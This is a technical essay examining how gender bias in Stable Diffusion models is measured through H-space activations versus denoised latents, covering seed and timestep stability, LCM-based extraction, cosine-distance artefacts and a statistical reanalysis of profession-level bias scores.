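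Sharing a seed within each triplet should also limit the problem. The starting noise strongly influences composition, so the figure often stays in roughly the same place when only the gender word changes. Sensitivity to layout is only a fault if the aim is to measure who appears in the picture, and it is useful for testing whether a model frames women differently from men.

### Stability across seeds

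A measurement can be stable across seeds, across timesteps, across prompt wordings, or under perturbations of the values. The evidence differs for each kind of stability.

Zeng and colleagues describe their vectors as stable across seeds, but they don't report how much the scores vary between seeds. Two of their procedures suggest that this variation matters. They average over seeds to reduce the influence of occasional traits, such as an unusual background. Before one of their analyses, they also centre the vectors separately for each seed. Without this, the vectors kept an offset that made the groups harder to tell apart, so part of $h$ seems to depend on the seed regardless of the prompt.

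For the denoised latent, Wu and colleagues ran one caption, about a person looking at falling balloons, with 1,000 seeds in version 2.0. The average similarity to the neutral latent was 0.789 for the feminine prompt and 0.829 for the masculine one. With that many seeds, the gap of 0.040 is unlikely to be due to chance. But they report only the averages, so we can't tell how often a single seed would give the opposite result.

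If the gap had a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, and the values followed a normal distribution, a single seed would wrongly point to the feminine prompt about 34% of the time. An average over five seeds would still be wrong about 19% of the time, and an average over 1,000 would almost never be wrong. Zeng and colleagues in effect claim that this spread is smaller in H-space, relative to the differences that matter. Neither paper gives the figures needed to check that.

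### Stability across timesteps

A score from H-space might depend on which timestep the researcher reads, a choice the denoised latent doesn't require.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence in favour of H-space. Its method redraws photographs in a painter's general style by adding a learned shift to $h$, so the researchers needed to know whether $h$ distinguishes styles at different noise levels. They took 500 paintings each by Van Gogh and Monet, added noise for timesteps 0, 10, 25 and 50, and recorded $h$ in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They plotted the vectors for each timestep with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat surface and tries to keep close neighbours together. The two painters' vectors formed separate clusters in all four plots.

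Each timestep has its own map, so the maps show that $h$ separates the painters at each of these timesteps, but not that the same painting has a similar $h$ at timestep 0 and at timestep 50. The maps come without a separation score, and t-SNE can make groups look further apart than they are. There is also no matching map of the latents, and the latents might separate the painters too, since Van Gogh and Monet used different colours. The difficulty of the test depends on what timestep 50 means. On Stable Diffusion's scale of 1,000 timesteps, a picture at timestep 50 is only lightly noisy, but if 50 is the last of 50 sampling steps, the picture would be almost pure noise.

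Lee and colleagues also gave the network different paintings rather than different prompts, and two famous painters probably differ much more than "a doctor" and "a male doctor" do. In their method, the small network that produces the style shift receives the timestep as an input, so the method doesn't assume that $h$ behaves the same way at every timestep.

The best evidence against H-space being more stable comes from *SCALEX* itself. Zeng and colleagues write that the values of $h$ in ordinary generation are "noisy and highly dependent on the denoising timestep", and that reading them directly gives unstable and entangled vectors. They distinguish these vectors from learned directions, which can stay useful across timesteps.

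It makes sense to distinguish a learned direction from a raw reading. A learned direction is optimised or averaged over many pictures, so most of what varies between pictures and timesteps has cancelled out. A raw reading for one prompt still contains all of that variation, and a bias score that needs no training has to use raw readings. To deal with this, Zeng and colleagues read $h$ from a latent consistency model, which estimates the finished image in a single step. That may well work, but then at least part of the stability comes from the consistency model rather than from H-space.

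Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, also found that $h$ can change abruptly. They link sudden jumps in its values during the first 40% of denoising to visible errors such as extra fingers. Their method keeps a running average of each value and scales down the 10% that depart from it most. In SDXL, this lowered a score for distorted bodies from 0.227 to 0.074 without retraining. They consider H-space a good place for this correction because they think it is less noisy than the rest of the network. But the jumps are a source of error for anyone who reads $h$ at a single early timestep.

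### Stability under perturbation

Kwon and colleagues' random shifts are the main evidence that H-space tolerates disturbance better than the predicted noise does. Lim and colleagues later ran a similar test on SDXL, a text-to-image model, by scaling down randomly chosen values of $h$ early in denoising. With 10% of the values reduced, the pictures looked almost the same, and with 50% their content was largely intact. FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones, rose only from 18.86 to 20.59.

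In both experiments, the researchers disturbed $h$ and looked at the resulting image. The image may stay largely intact only because so much of it comes through the skip connections. A bias measurement instead needs $h$ to stay nearly the same when the input noise changes but the prompt doesn't.

Lim and colleagues have a mathematical argument that bears on this. A downsampling layer, which shrinks the grid on the way to the bottleneck, replaces each small patch with a weighted sum of its values. If the weights are $\lambda_{i,j}$ and the noise in each cell is independent with the same variance, the variances add up in proportion to the squared weights. The standard deviation of the noise therefore changes by the factor

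$$\lVert K \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_{i,j}^2}$$

With nine weights of 1/9, for example, the noise shrinks to a third of its size while an even patch of colour keeps its value. Lim and colleagues report average factors of about 0.20 and 0.15 for SDXL's downsampling layers, which together would leave roughly 3% of the original noise.

The proof covers much less than a U-Net, so it gives weaker support than it appears to. It treats a single linear layer acting on a single channel, whereas real layers add up filtered versions of hundreds of channels, along with their noise. After one such layer, neighbouring cells share some of the same noise, so its assumption that the noise is independent no longer holds for the next layer. The proof also leaves out the U-Net's attention and other non-linear operations.

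Another difficulty for a bias score is that the factor measures only the change in noise, while cosine distance depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. Nine equal weights with a combined factor of 0.2 would reduce the noise to 20%, but they would also reduce an even patch of colour to 60%. The ratio would therefore improve threefold, the same as with plain averaging.

Lim and colleagues call this argument a "limited justification" and state that it doesn't directly prove that meaning is concentrated in H-space. They add that the noise reduction is hard to see because the bottleneck has a low resolution, so researchers usually infer it from theory and earlier work. The earlier work they cite is again by Kwon and colleagues.

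Even a complete proof would only compare the bottleneck with the shallower layers of a network processing a noisy input. The sampler has already removed the noise from the denoised latent $z_0$, which still varies between seeds because the content of the picture changes, including which doctor appears, the pose and the background. The variance argument doesn't cover this variation, and much of it may also be present in $h$.

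### Stability under rewording

Zeng and colleagues tested whether their H-space scores stay stable when the wording changes, such as from "a female doctor" to "a doctor who is a woman". The pattern of scores across professions mostly stayed the same. They did not run the same test on the denoised latent.

Wu and colleagues came close to testing how wording affects the denoised latent. They used "woman" and "man" in the captions but "female" and "male" in the profession sentences, and the denoised latent leaned masculine with both pairs of words. The sentences also differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but it makes it hard to argue that the denoised latent gives erratic results on average. If H-space has an advantage here, it is more likely to be in the scores for individual prompts than in the overall direction.

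### A test that would settle the question

*SCALEX* includes no direct comparison of the two spaces, though one would be fairly simple to run, because every ordinary generation produces both $h$ and $z_0$. A researcher could take 100 of Wu and colleagues' profession sentences in their neutral, feminine and masculine forms, and run all 300 prompts with the same 50 seeds in Stable Diffusion 1.5. From these 15,000 generations, they would calculate a score for each sentence $p$ and seed $s$:

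$$\Delta_{ps} = d(v_f, v_0) - d(v_m, v_0)$$

Here $v_0$, $v_f$ and $v_m$ are the vectors for the neutral, feminine and masculine prompts, taken either from H-space at a fixed timestep or from the denoised latent. A positive score means the neutral prompt is closer to the masculine one.

The sizes of the scores are not comparable between the spaces, since distances in one may be larger throughout. The useful comparison is between the variance from sentence to sentence, $\sigma_B^2$, and the variance from seed to seed for the same sentence, $\sigma_W^2$. When the researcher averages over $n$ seeds, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between sentences is

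$$R_n = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/n}$$

For this share to reach 90%, $n$ must be $9\,\sigma_W^2/\sigma_B^2$. If the two standard deviations are equal, nine seeds are enough. If the standard deviation between seeds is three times the other, 81 are needed. The space that needs fewer seeds is more stable for this purpose, and comparing the two values of $n$ would also show how much computation it saves.

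For a fair comparison, if the researcher reads $h$ from a latent consistency model, the denoised latent should be the one that the same model predicts in the same step. Otherwise, the consistency model's effect would be mistaken for an effect of using H-space. Reading $h$ at several timesteps in the ordinary model would show how much the choice of timestep matters, and repeating part of the test with reworded prompts would show how much the wording matters. Including the predicted noise would connect the results to Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

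A stable score can still be wrong, so the researcher should also count the women and men in the images from the neutral prompts, which the test generates anyway, and check which space predicts those counts better. Steadier scores from $h$ would matter little if the denoised latent predicted the counts more accurately.

A small additional experiment could test the explanation based on position. The researcher would shift a finished picture by 32 pixels, encode the original and the shifted copy, add the same noise to both, and run the U-Net once on each to obtain $h$. Both pictures show the same person, so any distance between them is an error when measuring gender. Dividing that distance by the typical distance between a masculine and a feminine prompt, separately in each space, would show whether the coarser grid of H-space helps.

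## How one vector is obtained for each prompt

To compare "a doctor" with "a female doctor", a researcher needs a vector for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues get one by running the U-Net a single time on random noise and saving the output of its middle block. They use a version of Stable Diffusion that an add-on called LCM-LoRA has turned into a latent consistency model (LCM), which predicts the finished image in one or a few steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the procedure is as follows:

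1. Load the model and add the LCM-LoRA weights.
2. Choose a seed and generate the starting noise, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each.
3. Convert the prompt into a text embedding.
4. Run the U-Net once on the noise and the text embedding, at the first and noisiest timestep.
5. Save the output of the middle block, which has 1,280 values at each of 8 by 8 positions.
6. Discard the later steps. An LCM normally adds noise to its first prediction and denoises again, and takes two to six rounds to produce a good image.
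7. Flatten the grid into a single list of 81,920 numbers.
8. Do the same for the other prompts with the same seed, then repeat everything with more seeds.

### Why the seeds have to match

The seed affects $h$ as well as the prompt. *Decoding Diffusion* therefore compares only vectors from the same seed and averages the differences over several seeds. To see why, suppose the vector for prompt $p$ and seed $s$ is a sum of three parts:

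$$h_{p,s} = a_s + b_p + e_{p,s}$$

Here $a_s$ depends only on the seed and $b_p$ only on the prompt, while $e_{p,s}$ depends on the combination of the two. For example, $e_{p,s}$ would capture a hat that appears only with one prompt and one seed. Subtracting the vector for "a doctor" from the vector for "a female doctor" cancels $a_s$ if both use the same seed. With different seeds, the result would also include the difference between two random compositions. Averaging over $n$ seeds shrinks the remaining $e$ terms by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so nine seeds reduce them to about a third.

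Cosine distance compares whole vectors, including $a_s$, so $a_s$ can change which vector is closer to the neutral one. Suppose the neutral, male and female vectors are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 0.5). The male vector points the same way as the neutral one, so its distance from the neutral one is 0, while the female vector's is 0.11. If the seed adds a third value of 10 to all three vectors, the distances become 0.018 for the male vector and 0.001 for the female one. The female vector is now closer, although the prompts' own contributions haven't changed.

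Subtracting each seed's average vector beforehand would remove the shared part. Zeng and colleagues do this before a principal component analysis, but compute cosine distances directly on the flattened vectors. They don't give the number of seeds in their implementation notes. *Decoding Diffusion* leaves further study of the seed's influence to future work.

### What a consistency model predicts

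When a diffusion model samples without adding fresh randomness, each starting noise follows a fixed path to one finished latent. An ordinary U-Net moves along this path in small steps. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Consistency Models*, trained a network to jump from any point on the path straight to its end. They call the mapping a consistency function, $f(z_t, c, t)$, where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ the text embedding and $t$ the timestep. All points on one path must give the same answer:

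$$f(z_t, c, t) = f(z_{t'}, c, t')$$

The network still predicts noise, and a formula converts this into an estimate $\hat z_0$ of the finished latent. The function then mixes the estimate with its input:

$$f_\theta(z_t, c, t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,z_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,\hat z_0$$

At timestep 0, $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0, so the function returns a finished latent unchanged.

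For training, a program takes the latent of a real captioned picture and adds noise up to timestep $t_{n+1}$. The original diffusion model then moves it to a less noisy timestep $t_n$. The training penalises any distance $d$ between the two predictions of the finished latent:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f_\theta(z_{t_{n+1}}, c, t_{n+1}),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat z_{t_n}, c, t_n)\big)\right]$$

The second prediction comes from $\theta^-$, a slowly updated average of the network's weights. The function is exact at timestep 0, so agreement between neighbouring timesteps carries the correct output from the clean end of the path to the noisy end.

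This makes the first step of an LCM quite different from the first step of the original model. The original model learns to minimise squared error, so its best estimate is the average of all pictures that fit the noisy input. At the start, almost any picture of a doctor fits, so the estimate is a blur of many doctors. An LCM has to predict the particular doctor that this noise leads to. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect the LCM's first activation to combine information that the original model spreads over many timesteps.

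If that works as intended, it has a drawback for measuring bias, because a neutral vector from one seed would describe one doctor, who might be a man with one seed and a woman with the next. Averaging over ten seeds would then have about the same sampling error as looking at ten images. A vector that blended many doctors would be less precise, but it might represent the mixture better.

### The add-on and its guidance setting

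Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, made this training cheaper by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than $W_0$. The correction has 67.5 million trainable numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.98 billion in the full model, and 197 million for SDXL, compared with 3.5 billion. It also works on fine-tuned versions of the same model without further training, so a researcher could apply the extraction procedure to those too.

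The add-on also builds in classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally runs the U-Net both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{with}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$ are the two noise predictions, and the guidance scale $\omega$ sets how much the difference between them is exaggerated. An ordinary guided step runs the network once for each prediction, so it produces two values of $h$. An LCM is trained to predict the guided result in one run, so it produces only one. Luo and colleagues fixed $\omega$ at 7.5 when they trained LCM-LoRA. Strong guidance usually makes images less varied, so the vectors may describe a narrower range of doctors than an unguided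 model would generate. Using guidance is defensible because most people generate images with it, but the procedure can't show how bias changes with $\omega$.

### Whether the middle layer follows the output

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons to expect the LCM's H-space to match the original model's. First, the shifts that Kwon and colleagues learned worked across timesteps. Second, LCM training makes the network reproduce the original model's final image from any timestep, and Zeng and colleagues believe this also aligns the intermediate layers.

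The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the training loss compares only finished latents. It has no term for the middle block, and very different values of $h$ can lead to the same output. In the earlier two-value example, the vectors were (4, 3) for "a doctor", (1, 0) for "a male doctor" and (0, 1) for "a female doctor", and the neutral vector was closer to the male one (0.2 against 0.4). Suppose training doubles the second value in the middle block and the next layer halves it again. Every image stays the same, but the distances become 0.45 for the male vector and 0.17 for the female one, which reverses the bias score.

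Such a drastic change is unlikely, since the add-on starts from the original network and makes a limited correction. But smaller changes could matter when the scores are small. The consistency between predictions is also imperfect. An LCM needs several rounds to produce a good image because its first prediction is worse than later ones, and the procedure uses only the first.

Other distilled models, which also learn to generate in fewer steps, provide some indirect evidence. In a master's thesis, *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models*, Loos (2025) trained simple classifiers on averaged middle-block values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 80% for SD-Turbo and 73% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 83% for SDXL-Turbo and 79% for SDXL. The distilled models evidently kept useful information in the middle block, but not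 exactly the same information as the slower models. Some of the gap may come from image size, because Loos used 512-pixel images throughout, which is the default size only for the Turbo models.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether directions transfer between networks by computing a man-to-woman offset in the LCM's H-space and adding it to $h$ in an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures changed from men to women, which suggests that the two networks share at least this direction. But they show only example pictures, without a success rate or a comparison with other offsets.

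Even a high success rate would not show that the distances are valid. In the two-value example, doubling the second value changes the man-to-woman offset from (−1, 1) to (−1, 2). Adding the new offset to the original network would still turn men into women, so the check would succeed even though the bias score had reversed. A more relevant test would compute the scores for the same prompts and seeds in both networks and compare their rankings. Another test would run the LCM at several points along one path and measure how much $h$ changes, since consistency is the reason for using an LCM.

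### Size and cost

The middle block holds more numbers than the latent in every version of Stable Diffusion that Loos lists with a U-Net, and the gap is widest in SDXL:

| Model and default image size | Latent | Middle block | Ratio | Pixels per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 512 × 512 | 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 | 8 × 8 × 1,280 = 81,920 | 5 | 64 × 64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 768 × 768 | 96 × 96 × 4 = 36,864 | 12 × 12 × 1,280 = 184,320 | 5 | 64 × 64 |
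| SDXL, 1,024 × 1,024 | 128 × 128 × 4 = 65,536 | 32 × 32 × 1,280 = 1,310,720 | 20 | 32 × 32 |

SDXL starts with a larger latent and halves each side only twice, whereas the other two models halve each side three times. Its middle block therefore has 1,024 positions, compared with 64 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and keeps much more of the image's layout. Comparing the size of bias scores between these two models is therefore risky. Larger distances in SDXL could come from stronger gender associations or just from greater sensitivity to where things are in the image.

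On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, Zeng and colleagues extract a vector in about 1.1 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.3 seconds with SDXL. The time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so half a million captions would take about six days with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five weeks with SDXL. At four bytes per number, the vectors would fill about 160 gigabytes and 2.6 terabytes, respectively.

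Much of the saving comes from the latent consistency model (LCM) rather than from H-space. Generating an ordinary image with 50 steps and guidance takes 100 runs of the U-Net, while extracting a vector takes one. But an LCM can generate a complete image in about four runs, plus one decoder run. A researcher who only wants to save computation could therefore count genders in LCM images instead, although the gender shares might differ from those of the original model.

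### What a cosine over the whole grid measures

The cosine of two flattened grids is a weighted sum over positions. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the 1,280 values at position $i$, then

$$\cos(a, b) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_i\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\,\cos(a_i, b_i)$$

Positions with longer vectors count for more, whether or not they show the person. If all 64 positions have vectors of equal length and the person fills 16 of them, the rest of the picture gets three quarters of the weight. This split is approximate because attention layers also spread information between positions.

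The cosine partly reflects patterns unrelated to the picture's content. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) investigated three such patterns in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SD-Turbo. They added a little noise (timestep 50 of 1,000) to 500 photographs of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes, then ran the U-Net on them with an empty prompt.

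The first pattern is a positional embedding, a part of each vector that encodes that vector's place in the grid. Loos and Linhardt trained a linear classifier to predict a vector's row and column from its values alone. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time for the deeper blocks, including the middle block. Loos suspects that the network detects the image borders through the zeros that its convolution layers add around the edges.

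Positional information can cause errors when software matches an eye in one photograph to an eye elsewhere in another. It does less harm here because the cosine between flattened activations only compares values at the same position. Any part that depends only on position is the same for every prompt. Like the shared part from the seed, it makes all vectors more alike and can occasionally change which one is closer. Subtracting it may not help. When Loos subtracted the values of an empty image before matching points between photographs, the matches got worse.

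The second pattern is that activations at the corners resemble one another regardless of what the image shows there. To separate this from real similarity, Loos and Linhardt compared the same image regions when they lay in the corners and when they didn't. Loos found the effect in the middle block and its neighbours. The corners are 4 of 64 positions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 of 1,024 in SDXL, so they should have little influence on a bias score.

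The third pattern, small groups of positions with unusually long vectors, would be more serious because these vectors get extra weight in the cosine. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 25% of the photographs had at least one such group. However, Loos and Linhardt found these groups mainly in the second and third blocks of the enlarging half of the U-Net, after the middle block. Loos describes another type in the outermost blocks, near the input and output. These locations are a reason to read the middle block rather than a later one. Loos found neither type in SDXL.

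Zeng and colleagues' vectors come from pure noise and a prompt, so the size of these effects could differ. The positional pattern probably persists, since padding at the borders doesn't depend on the prompt or the noise level.

Loos also tested how blocks respond to colour, by gradually swapping the red and blue channels of a photograph and matching positions in the altered version to those in the original. Accuracy fell in the outer blocks but barely changed in the deeper ones. If the middle block is largely insensitive to colour, lighting would affect a gender score less, but differences in skin tone might be hard to detect. The test doesn't show whether the block is insensitive to colour, because position alone could have produced the matches. A follow-up with different photographs ruled out that explanation for three later blocks, but the middle block's accuracy there was too close to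 chance to support much of a conclusion.

### Averaging over positions

A researcher could avoid much of the dependence on layout by averaging $h$ over all positions, which is called pooling. If a doctor moves from the left to the right of the image, the average changes little. Pooling also leaves only 1,280 numbers per vector, which reduces its length by a factor of 64 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,024 for SDXL.

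Loos's classifiers used pooled values, so their accuracy shows how much information remains after pooling. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the middle block gave the best results, with 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 57% on CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and 38% on Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). In SDXL, the middle block was the best or close to the best. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, several other blocks did better on all three datasets.

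These results make pooling worth trying, but they don't show that it would improve bias scores. A trained classifier can give more weight to informative values and ignore the rest, while cosine distance uses them all as they are. Overall accuracy across many categories also doesn't show how well pooled values separate men from women.

Pooling also mixes the person with the background. As Loos points out, the average mostly describes the background when the background fills most of the image. Pooling also removes differences in framing, so it would be a poor choice for studying whether a model shows men's faces closer up than women's. Reporting both versions would help, because if a male default appears in the flattened vectors but disappears after pooling, layout is a likely explanation.

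### Which timestep to read

Zeng and colleagues read $h$ at the noisiest timestep, where research on images suggests that a diffusion model's internal values are least informative. In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added different amounts of noise to images and trained classifiers on the network's internal values. As the noise increased, accuracy rose to a peak at an intermediate level, then fell towards pure noise. They found the same pattern when they used the values to divide pictures of faces into regions.

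They explain it with a simplified model of the data. Each of $K$ classes has its own main features, and $\delta$ is the strength of details unrelated to the class. At noise level $\sigma_t$, the ratio of useful signal to everything else is roughly

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{C_t}{K-1}\left(\frac{1+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\delta^2}\,q(w^+)}{1+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\delta^2}\,q(w^-)}\right)^2, \qquad q(w) = (1-\delta^2)\,w+\delta^2$$

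where $w^+$ is the network's confidence in the correct class, $w^-$ its confidence in each wrong one, and $C_t$ a factor that slowly declines. Adding noise has two effects. It makes the network discard fine details, which helps, but eventually it also hides the class.

Suppose there are three classes and $\delta$ is 0.2. With little noise ($\sigma_t^2/\delta^2 = 0.1$) and full confidence in the correct class, the squared term is 1.2. With more noise (a ratio of 10) and 98% confidence, it rises to about 52. At a ratio of 100, if confidence drops to 40%, it falls to 1.6.

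The proof assumes a much simpler network than Stable Diffusion and classes whose features don't overlap, though the experiments with real images show the same rise and fall. A more important difference for H-space is that the network in these experiments can get information about the class only from the image, and noise destroys that information. In Zeng and colleagues' procedure, the prompt supplies "female doctor" in full at every timestep. So the decline towards pure noise may not apply, and the best timestep for images, which Loos put at about 50 of 1,000, may not be the best for prompts.

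Activations from an early step may be suitable for measuring bias, since Park and colleagues found that the prompt influences H-space most at the start. But in an ordinary model, they would miss anything determined in later steps.

Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026), in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, avoid choosing one timestep. They want a single sharp picture of what a model considers typical for a prompt such as "doctor". They start from 1,000 random noises and compute the average $h$ at the first timestep, $\bar h_t$. Then they adjust each noisy latent $z_i$ to bring its own activation closer to the average:

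$$\min_{z_i}\;\lVert h_t(z_i) - \bar h_t\rVert^2$$

After 300 adjustments, the method denoises every latent by one step and computes a new average. It repeats this for the first 10 of 20 steps and finishes the images normally. By then, the latents have converged on nearly the same picture.

Their tests suggest that one timestep is not enough in an ordinary diffusion model. When they aligned the latents at any single timestep, the final pictures differed. Replacing $h$ with the average, instead of adjusting the latents, also gave inconsistent pictures, because the skip connections still carried information from each starting noise. They used CLIP to sort images into types because they considered H-space too variable across timesteps.

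These findings are about controlling the final picture, and detecting an association may require less. They also come from ordinary models rather than LCMs, so they don't refute the idea that an LCM gathers the information into one step. They do make it unclear how many seeds are enough. In *Diffusion Mental Averages*, separate groups of 1,000 noises gave similar average pictures for most prompts, but smaller groups often gave visibly different ones. Measuring the difference between two prompts on the same seeds should take fewer seeds, because what the two prompts' activations share cancels out.

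The average pictures can show a model's default directly. For "soldier", the average picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a man, while the one from a variant for anime-style drawings showed a female cadet. But an average picture doesn't show how strong the default is. For "fan", which can mean an electric fan or a supporter, the average picture showed only the electric fan. So the average picture could show a man whether a model draws men 60% or 95% of the time. The method also takes about ten hours per prompt on an RTX 4080 graphics card, or about ten minutes in a rougher version with 5 adjustments per step instead of 300.

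## Measuring which gender a profession prompt defaults to

Once every prompt has a vector, a researcher can find a profession's default gender by comparing two distances. Zeng and colleagues compute

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the neutral prompt, $h_f$ and $h_m$ are the vectors for its female and male versions, and $d$ is cosine distance. A positive $\Delta$ means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male version.

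One of their prompts is "A doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room", and its other two versions begin "A female doctor" and "A male doctor". Suppose the female version lies 0.083 from the neutral one and the male version 0.066. Then $\Delta$ is 0.017, which is the average they report for doctors in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either distance alone is hard to interpret, because an extra adjective can change the lighting or the framing as well as the person. If "female" and "male" both change the framing in the same way, the subtraction removes most of that effect.

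### Ten professions in a hundred scenes

The experiment resembles the one Wu and colleagues ran on denoised latents with prompt triplets. ChatGPT wrote ten scenes for each of ten professions, such as a chef preparing sushi or a farmer herding sheep, and Zeng and colleagues made a male and a female version of each scene. They averaged $\Delta$ over each profession's scenes. As a check, they generated images from the neutral prompts and had CLIP label each as a man or a woman.

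| Profession | Δ, SD 1.5 | Images showing women, SD 1.5 | Δ, SDXL | Images showing women, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58.33% | 0.0107 | 60.00% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 41.67% | 0.0172 | 33.33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 11.67% | 0.0185 | 3.33% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25.00% | 0.0398 | 10.00% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23.33% | 0.0472 | 10.00% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45.00% | 0.0371 | 23.33% |
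| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10.00% | 0.0616 | 6.67% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 1.67% | 0.0428 | 6.67% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 1.67% | 0.0736 | 0.00% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 1.67% | 0.0917 | 0.00% |

Most professions with a high $\Delta$ have few women in their images, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that distances in H-space reflect bias in the model's output. They give no correlation coefficient for this table, but the published figures yield a Pearson correlation between $\Delta$ and the share of women of −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. The Spearman correlations, which use only the rank order, are −0.83 and −0.78 respectively.

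These correlations are strong, but they are estimated imprecisely from only ten points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from −0.50 to −0.97 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from −0.11 to −0.92 in SDXL. So a relationship very probably exists in both models, though it could be quite weak in SDXL.

The choice of professions also limits the test. Teacher is the only one whose images show mostly women, and the list doesn't include nurse or receptionist. The table therefore doesn't show whether $\Delta$ turns clearly negative for a profession that a model draws mostly as female. Adding nurses would have been an easy way to check, since Gupta and Brown found that 65% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were women.

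### How precise the image shares are

All the percentages are multiples of 1/60, which suggests 60 images per profession and model, perhaps six for each scene. With 60 images, the margin of error near an even split is 12.7 percentage points. The margin is wider for conclusions about doctors or teachers in general, beyond the ten scenes, because images of the same scene tend to resemble one another.

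Many of the professions therefore can't be distinguished by the gender split in their images. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the differences between teacher, doctor and scientist could all be due to chance, as could those between lawyer, farmer and chef. Engineer, construction worker and pilot each have one woman in 60 images. In SDXL, a profession with no women in 60 images could still have a true share of women of up to about 6%, so pilots and construction workers may not differ from police officers or engineers.

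The images don't establish an order for pilots and engineers, so we can't tell whether $\Delta$ ranks them correctly. The rank correlation depends mostly on the contrast between a few professions with many women and a few with almost none.

The values of $\Delta$ have sampling error too, and the table gives no error margins. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the values for chef, lawyer, farmer and doctor are within 0.0032 of one another, so their order might well change with another set of seeds.

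### Where the score and the images disagree

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, doctors have a slightly higher $\Delta$ than chefs, which should mean a slightly stronger male default. But 27 of the 60 doctors are women, compared with 7 of the 60 chefs, a 33-point gap that is far too large to be chance. Even if the tiny difference in $\Delta$ is noise, the two professions have nearly the same score when their images are very different. Scientists and chefs are a similar pair in SDXL. They score 0.0172 and 0.0185, but a third of the scientists are women, compared with only 2 of the 60 chefs.

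Fitting a straight line to the table shows how poorly $\Delta$ predicts the share of women. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the line predicts 47% women when $\Delta$ is zero and falls by 11 points for every 0.01 increase in $\Delta$. It predicts 28% women for doctors (the images show 45%), 32% for chefs (12%) and −5% for pilots. For SDXL, the line predicts 32% for teachers, where the images show 60%. A curve that levels off near zero would avoid negative percentages, but no curve could separate doctors from chefs, whose scores are nearly the same.

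A simple model of the neutral vector helps to explain why this can happen. Suppose that all the gendered vectors have length 1 and that the neutral vector is a blend of them, with weight $p$ on the female version:

$$h_0 = (1-p)\,h_m + p\,h_f$$

Substituting this into the definition of $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{(1-2p)\; d(h_f, h_m)}{\lVert h_0 \rVert}$$

The length $\lVert h_0 \rVert$ is close to 1 if the male and female versions are similar. The result is almost the same if the neutral vector matches the female version for a fraction $p$ of the seeds and the male version for the rest, instead of blending the two. The average of $\Delta$ over seeds is then $(1-2p)\,d(h_f, h_m)$.

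So even in this ideal case, $\Delta$ depends on both the default, $1-2p$, and the distance between the male and female versions of the profession, which is unrelated to which version is the default. If a model draws male and female pilots very differently, the score for pilots will be large for that reason too.

Dividing $\Delta$ by $d(h_f, h_m)$ would remove this second influence and need no new vectors. Zeng and colleagues don't report that distance, but the model allows a rough check. With 11.67% women, the score for chefs implies a distance of 0.018 between male and female chefs. With 45% women, the score for doctors implies a distance of 0.17, more than nine times as large. If the true share of women among doctors is 33%, and the 45% reflects sampling error, the distance is still nearly three times as large as for chefs. Male and female doctors might differ that much more than male and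 female chefs do, but it seems more likely that the blend is too simple and that something other than the default adds to $\Delta$.

In the blend model, a score of zero corresponds to an even split, but the table gives reason to doubt this. SDXL's images of teachers are 60% women, yet their score is positive, which should mean more men. That result alone could be chance, since the margin of error for teachers just reaches 50%. But doctors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are also close to an even split, and their score is well above the near-zero score for teachers. A researcher who reads any positive $\Delta$ as a male default would probably misclassify some balanced professions.

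### Traits that come with the gender word

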